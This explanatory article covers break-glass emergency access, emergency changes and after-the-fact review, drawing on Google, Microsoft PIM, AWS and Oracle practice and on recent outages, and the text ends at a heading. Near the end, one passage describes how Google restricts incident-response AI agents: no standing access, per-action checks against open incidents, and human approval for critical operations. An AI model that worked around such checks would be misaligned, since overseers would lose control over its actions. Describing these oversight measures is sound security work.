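# Break-glass emergency access and after-the-fact review of urgent operational changes

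## What emergency access and emergency changes are

Break-glass access is emergency access to a computer system that bypasses the normal permission or approval process and leaves a log for someone to review later. The name comes from fire alarms with instructions to break the glass in an emergency. An emergency change is a change to a live system that goes through a shortened approval process because waiting would cause harm. Hospitals, banks, government departments and software companies use one or both. Both depend on the quality of the review that follows the action.

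### Why changes need approval, and why outages strain the rule

Production is the set of live systems that serve real users, as opposed to test systems. Changes to production are a common cause of outages. Google's *Introduction* to its 2016 book on running large services attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. That figure is a decade old and comes from one company, but *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025), a study of outages at web, cloud and gaming services, also lists configuration errors as the leading cause of cloud failures. *Failures and Fixes* (Sillito and Kutomi, 2020) examined thirty incidents, which are unplanned interruptions or degradations of a live service, or security breaches. It traced ten to the deployment of new code or configuration and three more to infrastructure changes or maintenance, though its sample leans towards memorable failures. *Implementing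 Technology Change* (2021), from the UK regulator the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), gives a far lower share, 17% of the nearly 1,000 material incidents that firms reported to the FCA in 2019. These counts probably use different definitions of "change".

Organisations therefore put two checks between an engineer and production. One is whether the engineer is allowed to do this kind of thing at all. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues at Google, argues for limiting what even trusted staff can do, because people mistype commands, fall for phishing emails and lose control of their credentials, and because a single copy-and-paste error during an outage can make things worse.

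The other check is approval, which concerns whether this particular change should go ahead. DORA, a research programme on how organisations deliver software, gives approval two purposes: lowering the risk of a change, and meeting rules that require someone other than the author to sign it off. In many organisations the approver is a change advisory board, a group that reviews proposed changes to live systems and approves or rejects them. In others, a colleague reads the change. DORA's 2019 research found that heavy approval by people outside the team was correlated with slower delivery across organisations, and found no evidence that it was associated with fewer failed changes. This finding counts against approval by distant committees more than against review by a colleague.

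During an outage, requiring approval can do more harm than it prevents, because every minute spent finding an approver prolongs the failure. The repair may also be simple. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) describes rollback (restoring the previous version) as a widely used and efficient remedy when a change triggered the incident. Rollbacks of code or configuration made up about 15% of the remedies in that study.

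Sometimes the approval system itself is broken. Barrett and colleagues describe a bad update that makes the authorization system wrongly deny access on a large scale, so engineers have to bypass it to fix it. An outage can also disable the tools that teams use to communicate. In February 2017, a fault at Google logged millions of users out of their devices and services. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, recounts that teams had expected to manage the incident over Google Hangouts and Google Meet, which relied on those same logins. Full recovery took about 12 hours.

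### The terms, and how they come apart

Standing access is permission that a person or program holds all the time, whether or not they need it. An administrator who can delete a customer database at any time has standing access to it, and anyone who steals that administrator's password gains the same access. The usual alternative is just-in-time access, in which the system grants permission on request for a limited time and task and removes it automatically. DWP's *Security Standard* (2026), which governs privileged users at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, requires just-in-time access instead of permanent administrative access wherever technically feasible.

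Just-in-time access can be routine. A database administrator who requests the same role every Tuesday morning to install updates is using it without an emergency. Guidance from the UK Cabinet Office caps privileged sessions at 12 hours, which is long enough for a full working day.

An emergency change may not require extra access permissions. ServiceNow's *Change types*, documentation for a widely used change-tracking product, divides changes into the customary standard, normal and emergency types. Standard changes are low-risk, repeatable and approved in advance. Emergency changes, as the FCA describes them, must go in as quickly as possible, often in response to an incident, and firms rush some of the usual checks, which can raise the risk. An engineer who deploys software every day can reverse last night's release with the permissions she already has. The only unusual part is that the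 advisory board hears about it later. If her employer has approved such rollbacks in advance, the rollback is a standard change.

Break-glass access may not change any data. For example, a doctor may bypass the permission system only to read the record of an unconscious patient from another ward. The access still needs a review, because the doctor may have seen private information without a legitimate need.

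Organisations define break-glass access differently. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Protecting how you administer cloud services*, reserves the term for occasions when the normal ways of administering a system are unavailable, and treats high-risk access during normal operation as a separate subject. AWS's *Implement break-glass procedures* is broader, and includes security incidents and the absence of key staff among the triggers. An engineer who can sign in but whose approver is asleep would therefore qualify under the AWS definition but not the NCSC's. These differences affect counts of how often break-glass access is used.

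An emergency account is a separate, highly privileged account that an organisation keeps for use when normal sign-in or approval fails. Organisations can also provide break-glass access by giving a person's own account a stronger role for a short time. GCSB's *Privileged Access Management*, part of the New Zealand government's security manual, allows emergency accounts to be used only for tests or when normal authentication is impossible and the need is critical. The password should not expire, since that could lock everyone out during an emergency, and an agency can split it between two safes. The account should not belong to any individual, so the sign-in log will show which account was used but not who used it. A reviewer may have to identify the person from the record of who opened the safes.

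American federal usage differs again. In the security control reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-2 Mappings*, "emergency accounts" are short-term accounts that an organisation sets up quickly in a crisis, as distinct from accounts that already exist but are rarely used.

After-the-fact review examines an urgent action once it is over to judge whether it was necessary, correct and honest. Financial firms in the European Union are legally required to do it. Springlex's *Article 17 ICT change management*, a reprint of the EU rule, requires procedures for documenting, re-evaluating, assessing and approving emergency changes after they are implemented.

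### One night-time outage, from alert to review

An imaginary online shop loses £10,000 for every minute that customers cannot pay. At 02:05, a scheduled change to the payment service's settings goes live. It passed normal approval the previous afternoon but contains a mistake. Two minutes later, payments are failing and the monitoring system wakes the on-call engineer.

By 02:16 she has matched the start of the failures to the change. Her everyday role lets her read the payment settings but not edit them. The duty manager who approves changes at night would need about 20 minutes to wake up, sign in and read a request. She uses the break-glass tool instead.

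| Time | What happens | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|
| 02:07 | Payments fail; the engineer answers the alert | Incident number, time of the alert, who answered |
| 02:16 | She links the failures to the 02:05 change | Her notes and the graph she relied on |
| 02:18 | She takes break-glass access for one hour | Who: her name and device. When: 02:18. Why: the incident number. The security team gets an alert |
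| 02:20 | She puts back the previous settings file | What was done: a digital fingerprint of the file, and the servers that received it |
| 02:24 | Payments work again | Failure rate before and after |
| 02:26 | She opens the refund service's settings and alters nothing | What was done: the name of the file she read |
| 02:31 | She gives up the access, 47 minutes early | When access ended, and that she ended it herself |
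| Next day, 14:00 | A colleague from the payments team reviews the episode | Reviewer's name, findings, follow-up work |

This was both break-glass access and an emergency change, since she bypassed the limit on her permissions and the usual approval. Overlaps like this are probably why people use the two terms interchangeably.

The reason she gave in the record was an incident number. Barrett and colleagues call this structured justification, meaning a reason for access given as a reference that can be checked. Software can confirm that the incident was open at 02:18 and concerned payments, but it can do little to verify a free-text reason such as "urgent fix".

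The other detail is the fingerprint. The shop's emergency tool can do little besides install or read a settings file, so the log identifies exactly what she did. If the tool had opened a general command-line session, the log might have shown only that a session began. Barrett and colleagues warn that recordings of such sessions are hard to audit and that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many of them.

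The reviewer starts with need and correctness, which are easy to confirm. The alert was real, the approver was 20 minutes away, and the restored file matches the previous day's version. Checking honesty takes longer because the incident notes don't mention the refund settings. The engineer explains that she wanted to know whether the same faulty change was due to reach those settings too, and the release schedule lists it for 03:00. The reviewer records the explanation and requests a new tool that lets on-call engineers restore the last working settings without break-glass access. Barrett and colleagues recommend interpreting emergency use this way, since tasks that require break-glass access are often ones that the ordinary tools can't do safely.

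### When acting first is worth it

The engineer's choice at 02:18 has a simple arithmetic behind it. Acting first is worthwhile when

**outage cost per minute × approval delay in minutes > extra expected harm of acting unreviewed**

The right-hand side is the added chance of serious damage multiplied by the size of that damage. Suppose that skipping approval raises the chance of a £2 million disaster by 2 percentage points. The extra expected harm is then 0.02 × £2,000,000, or £40,000. At £10,000 per minute, a four-minute wait for approval would cost the same amount. She should therefore act without approval if it would take 20 minutes, at a cost of £200,000, but wait if it would take 2 minutes, at a cost of £20,000.

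That break-even point suggests speeding up normal approval instead of improving the emergency path. If the shop kept a second engineer awake who could read a request in two minutes, this outage would not justify an exception. DORA advises making the regular process fast and reliable enough to handle emergency changes too. Barrett and colleagues see a similar use for multi-party authorization, which requires a second person to approve an action before the system allows it. During an incident, it can let engineers skip slower code review without giving any one person unchecked power.

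The harm figure depends heavily on what the engineer plans to do. Restoring a file that worked yesterday carries a modest risk, but other repairs can do much more damage. During a 15-minute global outage at YouTube in 2016, engineers tried a risky procedure for shedding load and set off a cascading failure. Walcer and colleagues conclude that the riskiness of a repair should scale with the severity of the outage, though they accept that engineers may decide to bypass standard procedures when everything is broken. The formula can favour either waiting for approval or acting at once. If the possible damage were £20 million instead of £2 million, the extra expected harm would be £400,000 and the 20-minute wait would be worthwhile. If the approver were a tired manager who agrees to everything, approval would prevent no harm and waiting would be a pure loss. Nobody has these probabilities to hand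 during an emergency, so the formula is more useful for writing the rules beforehand than for deciding at the time.

The £40,000 also leaves out misuse, because it covers only honest mistakes. A resentful employee or a thief with the engineer's credentials could use a real outage as cover, or invent one. That risk exists every night the emergency path is open, even when nothing breaks, so it belongs in the cost of having the path. This is one reason AWS advises an alert whenever someone uses a break-glass role.

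The formula also leaves out habit, because it treats each outage separately. At £10,000 a minute, almost any delay looks too expensive, and staff who break glass every week stop regarding it as exceptional. Barrett and colleagues warn that without a culture of careful auditing, break-glass use can become routine and audits can become automatic approvals.

The formula also has no term for the quality of the later review. Acting first is supposed to move the check from before the action to after it. If the reviewer signs without reading, nobody checks the action at all, and the expected harm from the next unreviewed action goes up. In the invented shop, such a reviewer would never have asked about the refund settings.

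## Google's four ways to change production

Reviewers can examine each emergency action properly only if there are few. Google keeps break-glass use rare by giving engineers other ways to change production and requiring them to try those first. Beekley and Bird (2022) describe their team's order of preference in *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*. Both are site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep live services running and replace manual work with software where they can. Their team runs security services, and an outage in one can also make the systems it protects unavailable.

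### The order of preference

Engineers must use the highest option on the list that can do the job. Each step down gives a person more direct control over production.

The first way is automation, in which software makes the change without anyone starting or watching it. When the team adds new machines, for example, a program detects them and updates the network settings that send traffic to them. This delays the machines' start by several days, but the team accepts that because updating several services by hand would cause too many errors.

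The next way is to have a tool guide a person through the change. Before each release, the team tests the main tasks that users perform, one of which involves pressing a button on a physical security device. The team built a tool that sets up the test, waits for an engineer to press the button and then lets her approve the release. This takes a couple of minutes.

If no tool can make the change, an engineer can send a colleague the exact command she wants to run and her reason for running it. If the colleague approves, she can run that command once. Approval takes about a minute. Beekley's example is an engineer who needs to steer traffic away from a failing region after the automation has missed the problem. The team mostly keeps this option for incidents and expects an engineer on a long-term project to build the missing tool first. It makes an exception for a few credentials that it replaces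 by hand, because automating the job would save only a couple of hours a year.

Break-glass access is the last option. An engineer may use it only if all of these conditions hold:

- An incident requires an immediate change to production.
- The tools don't support the change, or they are unavailable.
- The system for approving single commands is unavailable too.
- The engineer is someone who should have access to the thing she wants to change.

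The condition about approval is strict. Beekley and Bird describe a case in which the approval process itself can't be used, whereas the engineer in the invented online shop broke glass because her approver needed 20 minutes to respond. An unusable approval process should be rare unless one fault disables several systems, but repair tools do sometimes fail along with the service, as they did in Cloudflare's outages of November and December 2025. The team practises the break-glass procedure regularly, because people get bad at procedures they rarely use.

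The team began enforcing this order as a policy at the start of 2022. By the time of the talk, requests to run single commands had fallen by half compared with the previous year, and nobody on the team held standing access that they could use alone. This is one team's own account, and Beekley warned that other Google teams may work differently. The speakers didn't say how many requests there were or how often anyone broke glass. Better tools may explain the drop in requests, but so might a quieter year. The claim about standing access is firmer because the team can check it against a list of permissions.

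*Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) presents Google's wider case for restricting direct access to production. Under the company's rule, every change must come from automation, pass a software check beforehand or go through an audited break-glass mechanism. Google engineers studied a sample of post-incident reports and estimated that the rule could have prevented about 13% of the outages they counted as in scope, or made them less severe. Their estimate depends on judgements about what would have happened under the rule, and they work for the company that built the system.

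Czapiński and Wolafka also offered a simple calculation. If each of *n* people has a probability *p* of making a mistake that causes a major outage, and the mistakes are independent, then

**chance of at least one major outage = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If *p* is 0.1%, the chance is about 1.4% for a team of 14 and about 75% for 1,400 people. The 0.1% is an assumption, but the calculation shows why a company with a hundred such teams would worry about access that seems safe within each one.

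### How one person approves another's command

Having a colleague approve a single command is a form of multi-party authorization. Google describes how this works in another chapter of the 2020 book that contains Barrett and colleagues' work. The engineer adds a short prefix to her usual command to send it to a program called the Tool Proxy instead of straight to the server. The proxy logs the request and checks a policy that lists who may run which tools. If the command is sensitive, the proxy waits for someone from a named group to approve it. It then runs the command and returns the output. The servers accept direct connections only in break-glass situations, so the engineer can't normally bypass the proxy.

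The proxy has drawbacks. Someone must maintain it, its policy file can contain mistakes, and an outage could leave engineers unable to fix anything. Google runs several copies to reduce the risk of an outage. Czapiński and Wolafka also list fallbacks. If the approval service fails, an engineer can contact the people who run it or ask to act alone, giving a written reason. A request to act alone should alert the security team. If the proxy fails, the engineer can request temporary membership of a group with direct access.

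A second person can catch a mistyped server name. The approval step also hinders an attacker who has stolen one engineer's credentials, because the attacker must then deceive or compromise somebody else. But Barrett and colleagues point out that if everyone uses the same kind of company workstation, an attacker who can break into one can probably break into several and approve the request from another. For very risky operations, they suggest that the requester also confirm on a secured phone. This blocks an attacker who controls only the workstations, but not a dishonest employee who holds the phone.

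Social pressure is harder to fix with technology. An engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager, or a senior colleague standing at her desk, and an approver who can't refuse adds delay and very little protection. Barrett and colleagues suggest letting approvers refer a doubtful request to investigators afterwards, and having someone independent audit a share of approvals. Adkins, Valchev and colleagues, in *Building a Culture of Security and Reliability*, add that organisations should write down the grounds for refusal, so that a refusal doesn't look personal. They would exempt nobody because of seniority, and would let reviewers pass on a request they don't understand.

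### Safeguards on break-glass access

Barrett and colleagues recommend limiting the break-glass mechanism to very few people, generally only the SREs responsible for the system, and closely monitoring every use. They also recommend that the teams that run production test the mechanism regularly, so that they don't discover a fault in it during an outage.

The remaining safeguard restricts where people can use break-glass access. Google's internal network normally gives no extra trust to a computer because of its location. If the system that determines which computers to trust fails, engineers can go to "panic rooms", whose network connections Google trusts. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge the irony of relying on location, and Google compensates with additional physical access controls on the rooms.

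### Why a session log is weak evidence

Monitoring is useful only if the log shows what the engineer did. If she opens a general command-line session, the log entry looks the same whether she restarts a stuck program or copies customer records.

Recording the session helps only to a degree. Some programs constantly redraw the whole screen, so a reviewer has to replay the session to understand it. Several sessions can also share one connection, which mixes their activity together in the record. Google (2024) keeps complete transcripts of emergency command-line sessions and feeds commands into software that scans for malicious behaviour. It acknowledges that such detection works only after the fact and that people can evade it.

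Narrow commands, such as the online shop's tool for settings files, avoid much of this problem because each does only one job. Barrett and colleagues add that a reviewer can spot a file that never went through normal review by comparing the logged fingerprint with the company's stored versions. The approver can also see exactly what she is agreeing to.

The drawback is that somebody has to foresee the repair. For a rollback that no existing tool can perform, Barrett and colleagues suggest giving the administrator a flexible session through a restricted machine. The machine might connect only to the relevant servers and have no internet access, and a colleague might approve each command. These restrictions give the administrator fewer opportunities to do harm, though the reviewer still has a messy record to read.

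Emergency deployment of new code requires a different kind of record. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a check that normally stops unreviewed code from running on Google's production machines. A developer can override it with an emergency flag and a written justification. The log then points to a snapshot of the deployed code so that a reviewer can read it later. The system notifies both the central security team and the team that owns the service. At least once a day, a separate process looks for programs that don't meet current policy, including any that developers started with the emergency flag. This check matters because people can easily forget to remove a temporary fix after an outage.

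### Team review and central review

Google divides later reviews by purpose. Break-glass reviews usually stay within the team, and an SRE team might review the previous week's uses at its weekly meeting. Colleagues know what each command does and whether the job required it, so they are well placed to notice when someone keeps breaking glass to open a resource they have no obvious reason to need. The meeting also makes people somewhat embarrassed to have used emergency access when a normal tool would have worked.

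However, colleagues can be too forgiving, and they see only their own team's logs. An attacker who moves between teams' systems may leave just one or two odd actions in each. Google therefore has a central team look for security breaches across the company. That team can also set alarms that ordinary engineers don't know about. Beekley says a group that works across product areas also contacts his team after each break-glass use to ask whether there was a good reason.

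Central reviewers don't know the work as well as a person's colleagues do, but structured justifications give them some of that knowledge. Barrett et al. give the example of a support worker who looks at a customer's payment details and attaches a case number. Software can check that the details belong to the customer who opened that case. Google now requires each request for access to its more sensitive services to cite an ongoing production emergency.

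A valid incident reference shows that an incident existed, but not that everything the engineer did was part of the repair. The online shop's engineer, for example, had a valid incident number when she opened the refund settings.

Adkins and colleagues advise introducing mandatory justifications gradually. Staff could first give reasons voluntarily, then receive detailed error messages when a reason is invalid, and be denied access for invalid reasons only once most people give valid ones. A company that skipped these steps might lock out engineers during an outage because they mistyped a ticket number.

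### When emergency access becomes frequent

Routine break-glass use and rubber-stamp reviews, the two dangers that Barrett and colleagues warn about, make each other worse. If a careful review takes 20 minutes, three uses a week take an hour to review, but sixty take 20 hours. Few teams will spend half of a person's working week on that. Reviewers will skim instead, and engineers will learn that nobody asks difficult questions. In the 2020 book's chapter on deploying code, Google says that break-glass deployments must be rare because a reviewer who sees too many of them may be unable to tell an attack from ordinary work. An organisation in that position may have to rely on statistical detection, as some hospitals do with their access logs.

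The better remedy is to remove the need for emergency access. Beekley and Bird's team files a bug report when automation should have handled a change but didn't, and a feature request when nobody has built the automation yet. According to Google's 2024 account, its audits are similarly meant to find improvements to the normal tools that will make future requests unnecessary. Czapiński and Wolafka suggest tracking how often people use emergency procedures for things that aren't emergencies.

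A high count may mean that a tool is missing, that the existing tool often breaks down, or that the service is having more outages. Beekley calls frequent tool breakdowns the easiest way to slide down the list. A reviewer should therefore record why the normal route failed each time, because building a new tool won't help if engineers can't rely on the one they have. A new tool may also not be worth the time it takes to build. If it took 40 hours to build and saved two hours a year, it would take 20 years to recover that time. For a rare, low-risk task, a colleague's approval may be good enough indefinitely.

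### What Google has changed since 2022

Google's 2024 account describes narrower circumstances in which anyone can act alone. For the company's most security-critical services, even emergency access requires another person's approval, except during lockouts, when engineers would otherwise have no way back into their own systems. Google stores the keys for lockouts offline on tamper-resistant hardware. The lockout exception is close to Beekley and Bird's condition that the approval system must be unavailable. However, the 2024 account also uses "emergency access" for access that a colleague has approved, which Beekley and Bird would not have counted as break-glass. Comparing emergency-access figures from the two periods could therefore be misleading.

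Most other privileged access at Google is now just-in-time. An eligible engineer asks to join a role temporarily, gives a business reason and gets a colleague's approval. Membership typically lasts less than a day. Grants for the most critical services are rare enough that a security team audits every one.

Google is also applying the design to incident-response agents, AI systems that investigate incidents and may propose or carry out repairs. *AI in SRE*, a 2026 Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, rules out giving these agents direct, unilateral access to low-level infrastructure tools. The agents hold no standing access, and software checks that each proposed action relates to an open incident. A person approves critical operations, but an agent can resolve minor incidents by itself. In terms of the 2022 list, Google is treating a trusted agent as a new form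 of automation and not giving it break-glass access.

### Whether smaller organisations could copy it

Google can afford to build its own proxies and employ people to review their logs. *The Path to Zero Touch Production* (McCarthy, 2024) considers how other companies might pursue the same goal. In McCarthy's rough scheme, everyone has administrator access until a company reaches 10 to 20 engineers, unless it handles sensitive data. The company has separate standing roles for reading, engineering and administration by about 50 engineers, adds just-in-time access by about 500, and adopts Google's full rule later still. McCarthy supports that rule as a long-term aim but says it is "rarely your highest ROI for security", meaning the same money would usually buy more protection elsewhere.

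Czapiński and Wolafka's formula supports the same conclusion. If five engineers each have a 0.1% chance of making a disastrous mistake, the chance of at least one is only 0.5%. They also assume 14 people per on-call rotation, with two on call at any time, so a potential approver is always on duty. A company with five engineers probably has one on call at night. Requiring approval for every command would mean waking a second person for each incident, and people who are woken often enough may approve anything.

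Such a company would do better to start with guided tools. If the team has already reviewed a script that restores the last working settings, an engineer can run it at 2 a.m. without an approver. McCarthy estimates that 95% of the time, people who touch production don't need an open-ended session. If that rule of thumb is roughly right, a modest set of scripts could cover a lot of work. When engineers do need a session, he recommends AWS Systems Manager Session Manager, which includes central permissions and logging at no extra charge. The company would still face the limits of session logs, but it wouldn't have to build anything like the Tool Proxy.

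Independent review is the hardest part for a small company to reproduce. In a team of five, the reviewer is likely to be the engineer's friend or her boss, and there is no central team to look for patterns. Barrett and colleagues note that an outside auditor has a bias too, because he may want the client to hire him again. A small company could reasonably have a colleague read every break-glass record the next working day and pay an outsider to check a sample. McCarthy would also watch the number of break-glass uses and the average repair time while tightening access. If both rise, the new restrictions are probably hindering legitimate repairs.

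## Microsoft's temporary administrator roles and permanent emergency accounts

Google built its own system for granting temporary access, but organisations that can't do so can buy one. Microsoft sells Privileged Identity Management (PIM) as part of Entra ID, the service that signs people in to Microsoft 365 and the Azure cloud. PIM provides just-in-time access to administrator roles. Microsoft also advises customers to keep at least two emergency accounts with permanent administrator roles. Some security specialists object to this exception.

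### How an administrator activates a role

A role in Entra is a set of permissions. The most powerful one, Global Administrator, lets its holder change almost anything in an organisation's Microsoft systems. A person with an active role can use its permissions immediately, while a person with an eligible role must activate it first. Someone can therefore be permanently eligible for a role without having standing access.

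Suppose an administrator needs to repair her company's email settings and is eligible for the role that covers them. Microsoft sets out the process roughly as follows:

1. She picks the role from her list and says how long she needs it. She can also limit it to particular resources.
2. She proves her identity with a second factor, such as a phone app or a security key.
3. She types a reason.
4. If the role requires approval, the request waits for an approver.
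5. PIM makes the role active within seconds.
6. When the time runs out, or when she gives the role up early, PIM removes it within seconds.

Privileged Identity Management (PIM) records the request, including the role, the reason, the start time and the duration. To learn what the administrator did with the role, a reviewer must also read the logs of the affected services.

Each organisation decides how strict the steps are and sets the time limit, from one to 24 hours. According to Microsoft, PIM may skip the identity check if the user already used a second factor earlier in the session, though the organisation can require a fresh sign-in. The organisation can also require a ticket number, but PIM, unlike Google's software, doesn't check it against any ticketing system, so it accepts invented numbers.

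When a role requires approval, Microsoft gives approvers 24 hours to respond, and customers can't change that limit. The first approver to respond decides the request, and nobody can approve their own. Someone who needs the role at 2 a.m. must wait until an approver reads the email and responds.

When her role expires, PIM removes it, but an application may have cached the role and keep letting her in for a while.

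If a temporary role needs no approval, an administrator can get it almost at once, day or night, so many urgent repairs don't require an emergency account. AWS's *SEC10-BP05 Pre-provision access* likewise recommends temporary elevation for most incidents and reserves break-glass access for when the usual sign-in system has failed.

### How well organisations use temporary roles

Nobody seems to have published counts of how often approvers accept requests automatically, people renew roles they don't need, or roles are broader than the task requires. The available evidence consists of vendor surveys and security assessors' impressions.

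CyberArk, which sells tools for controlling privileged access, released one such survey in January 2026. SecurityBrief reported that it covered 500 American professionals. Only 1% said their organisation had fully adopted just-in-time access, while 91% said at least half of its privileged access was always on. Another question found that 63% said employees bypass controls to work faster. CyberArk benefits if access looks badly managed, and the figures are respondents' own estimates. They also don't measure how carefully organisations grant temporary access.

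A survey by another vendor, Keeper, found that 13% of organisations audit privileged access once a year or less, according to BetaNews' *Privileged access management is key to enterprise defense*. Renewals could keep an unneeded role active for a long time in such an organisation, but the survey didn't count unneeded roles.

Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026) is based on real audits but also gives no counts. Its assessors often find time limits above four hours. Users can choose a shorter period but tend to leave the setting unchanged. If a repair takes 15 minutes and the role stays active for eight hours, the access is unnecessary for 97% of that time. The assessors also find companies that put Global Administrator under PIM but leave other powerful roles permanently active.

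Compass Security recommends limiting the most powerful roles to two to four hours and requiring human approval. For roles that a service desk uses every day, it recommends a limit of 10 to 12 hours and no approval, because constant requests tire approvers out. A company that followed this advice would grant most requests automatically, so a high rate of automatic approval is not a fault in itself. It would be more useful to know how often approvers refuse requests for Global Administrator.

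*Activate my Azure resource roles in Privileged Identity Management* describes an option Microsoft has added as a partial remedy for roles that are too broad. It lets a person activate a smaller role than the one they are eligible for, and an AI assistant can suggest one based on their stated reason. The option helps only if the organisation turns it on and the person chooses a smaller role.

### Why emergency accounts stay outside the process

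To activate a role, an administrator needs a working sign-in service, a second factor, PIM itself and sometimes an approver. Microsoft lists the failures that its emergency accounts should survive:

- The company's own identity provider, a separate system that vouches for staff to Microsoft, stops working.
- The administrators' phones or the multifactor service are unavailable, so nobody can complete the identity check.
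- The last person with Global Administrator access leaves, and someone disables her account in the company's own directory.
- A natural disaster takes down mobile or other networks.
- Every top administrator role is eligible, activation requires approval, and there are no approvers.

A cautious company can cause the last failure through its own settings. If it names no approvers, PIM sends approval requests to administrators whose roles are currently active. If the company has made all of those roles eligible rather than permanently active, there may be no active administrator. In that case, nobody can approve an administrator's request to activate a role.

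Microsoft's rules for emergency accounts follow from these failures.

| Rule | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Keep two or more accounts | The loss of one account or its key |
| Create them directly in Entra | Failure of the company's directory or identity provider |
| Make the Global Administrator role permanently active | Failure of PIM, or a missing approver |
| Use a passkey (such as one on a physical security key) or a certificate, and a different method from other administrators | Stolen passwords, and one fault that locks everyone out |
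| Exempt them from access policies that block or restrict sign-in | A policy that blocks the account during the emergency |
| Prevent credentials from expiring | Lockout after long disuse |
| Store credentials in fireproof safes in separate places | Fire, theft or an absent colleague |
| Alert other administrators to every sign-in | Unnoticed misuse |
| Test at least every 90 days, and after relevant staff changes | Faults that nobody has noticed |

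An emergency account that is exempt from access policies still needs a second factor. Microsoft began extending multifactor sign-in to all users in 2024. Christopher (2024) asked on Microsoft's forum how this could work for an emergency account not tied to any person. A volunteer moderator suggested a security key, which Microsoft's guidance now also recommends.

In the regular test, authorised staff sign in, carry out an administrative task and confirm that the alert goes off. They also update the list of people who may use the accounts. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* warns that a company that skips these tests may discover during a crisis that its credentials have expired or its alerts don't work.

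After each use of an emergency account, Microsoft wants a team to preserve the logs and decide whether the use was a drill, a real emergency or misuse. An emergency counts as real only if no administrator could use a regular account. The engineer in the imaginary online shop would not have met this condition, because her regular sign-in still worked. The team then checks whether each action fitted the authorised purpose.

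### The dispute over standing emergency permissions

An emergency account must work when other controls have failed, so those controls can't protect it. An attacker who signed in to one would have full power immediately, without needing anyone's approval. The alert might reach other administrators too late. Physical keys in safes make remote theft much harder, which is the main reason to tolerate the risk. Compass Security also accepts the risk, and would allow permanent active roles only for emergency accounts.

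Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson (2025) reject the exception for permanent emergency accounts in *The Data Enclave Advantage*, a white paper from a company that proposes its own system for temporary data access. They call standing emergency access "fundamentally flawed" and say that it often contributes to the incidents it should help to solve. Under their alternative, an emergency account has no permissions and can only request them. Several authorised people must approve the request. The system then alerts the security team and grants the permissions for a very short, preset period, after which it removes them automatically.

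The advantage of this design is that a thief who stole the account would still have to deceive several people, and the alert would go out before he could do any damage. However, the paper's evidence is weak. Its main example is an attack on Microsoft in which, it says, the intruder used "exactly this type" of account. Elsewhere, the paper describes that account as a legacy test account that had gathered excessive privileges over time, which is different from an emergency account with its key in a safe and an alert on every sign-in. The example supports removing forgotten permissions, but it is little evidence of whether well-kept emergency accounts cause breaches.

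Practitioners disagree about how many standing emergency permissions to keep. Merill polled readers in *Service Principal as a 'Plan B' emergency access break-glass account* on whether to give an application permanent Global Administrator rights as a second way to regain access, and the 817 votes produced no consensus. An application might get in when people can't, but it would add another set of credentials that attackers could steal.

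### What happened when the approval service failed

The request-only design would be vulnerable to a PIM outage like the one on 22 December 2025. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), PIM malfunctioned for some customers from 08:05 to 18:30 UTC that day. Microsoft had been rolling out a change to how PIM manages its databases. The early stages went well, but on more heavily loaded servers the change used too much processing power. PIM ran out of database connections and began to reject or delay requests.

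Affected customers could have trouble activating roles, approving other people's requests and giving up roles early. Automatic expiry kept working, so an administrator who had activated a two-hour role at 07:30 would have lost it at 09:30 and might not have been able to get it back. The number of people with working access could therefore fall as the outage went on.

A request-only emergency account that relied on PIM would have had the same problem. Its owner could have signed in, but her request and each approval might have failed. Each additional required approval makes failure more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each call to the service independently succeeds 80% of the time. One request and one approval would both succeed 0.8², or 64%, of the time. One request and three approvals would all succeed 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of the time. Microsoft reports that some repeated requests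 did succeed, but retrying takes time during an emergency.

A permanent emergency account would probably have worked, because Microsoft's list of affected actions doesn't include signing in or using a role that was already active. Most customers would have had nothing urgent to repair and could have waited for PIM to recover, but the account would have mattered to a company that had its own outage on the same day.

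It wasn't the first such failure. Swami (2024), in *Has anyone experienced Privileged Identity Management (PIM) Outage?*, reported in July 2024 that users couldn't obtain roles, and another forum member confirmed that it was a known fault. Companies should plan for this risk, although two failures in 17 months are too few to establish a rate.

Bistolfi and colleagues' design is good for urgent work while the approval service is running, but it can't replace a last way back in, such as Google's offline keys for lockouts. Running the approval service on separate infrastructure would have helped in December 2025, but the separate service could fail as well, and somebody would then need a way in that required no online approval. PIM couldn't enforce the design's rule anyway, since Microsoft's *Lab 26* confirms that a customer can't require approval from two people.

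### Amazon's and Oracle's alternatives

AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* also warns against emergency access that depends on the same identity provider as normal access. It recommends setting up a separate cloud account used only in emergencies and creating the necessary roles in advance, because the tools for creating them may be down. It also advises customers to write a specific procedure for each kind of failure, since staff may be tempted to overuse a general one.

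Amazon wants peers or managers to approve emergency access where appropriate, with substitutes if the first approvers are unavailable. But in one of its designs, each emergency administrator has a personal password and sign-in device that work without the company's identity provider. Approval in that design could be a rule that people follow rather than a technical barrier. Administrators could then still get access if the request system failed, and an alert would reveal anyone who signed in when no emergency was open.

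Oracle offers a way to require two people for emergency access without an approval service. One person holds the emergency account's password and another holds the physical sign-in device, so neither can sign in alone. This addresses much of Bistolfi and colleagues' concern about a single stolen identity, and it would have kept working on 22 December. A Microsoft customer could do something similar by giving one person the security key and another its PIN.

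Oracle also advises limiting the account to the permissions needed to restore access, whereas Microsoft gives its emergency accounts the Global Administrator role. Narrower permissions reduce the damage a thief could do, but they may not cover a failure that nobody foresaw. Dividing the credentials also means that one unreachable colleague can block access to the account. A company that uses this method should give its second emergency account to a different pair of people.

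## Cloudflare's outages of November and December 2025

Cloudflare sits between websites and their visitors to speed up delivery and block attacks, so its faults can take many unrelated companies offline. In November 2025, one fault hit both its network and the sign-in service that guards its internal tools. This left engineers with less to fall back on than Microsoft's outage the next month, in which the approval service failed but sign-in and existing roles still worked.

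### How the outages began

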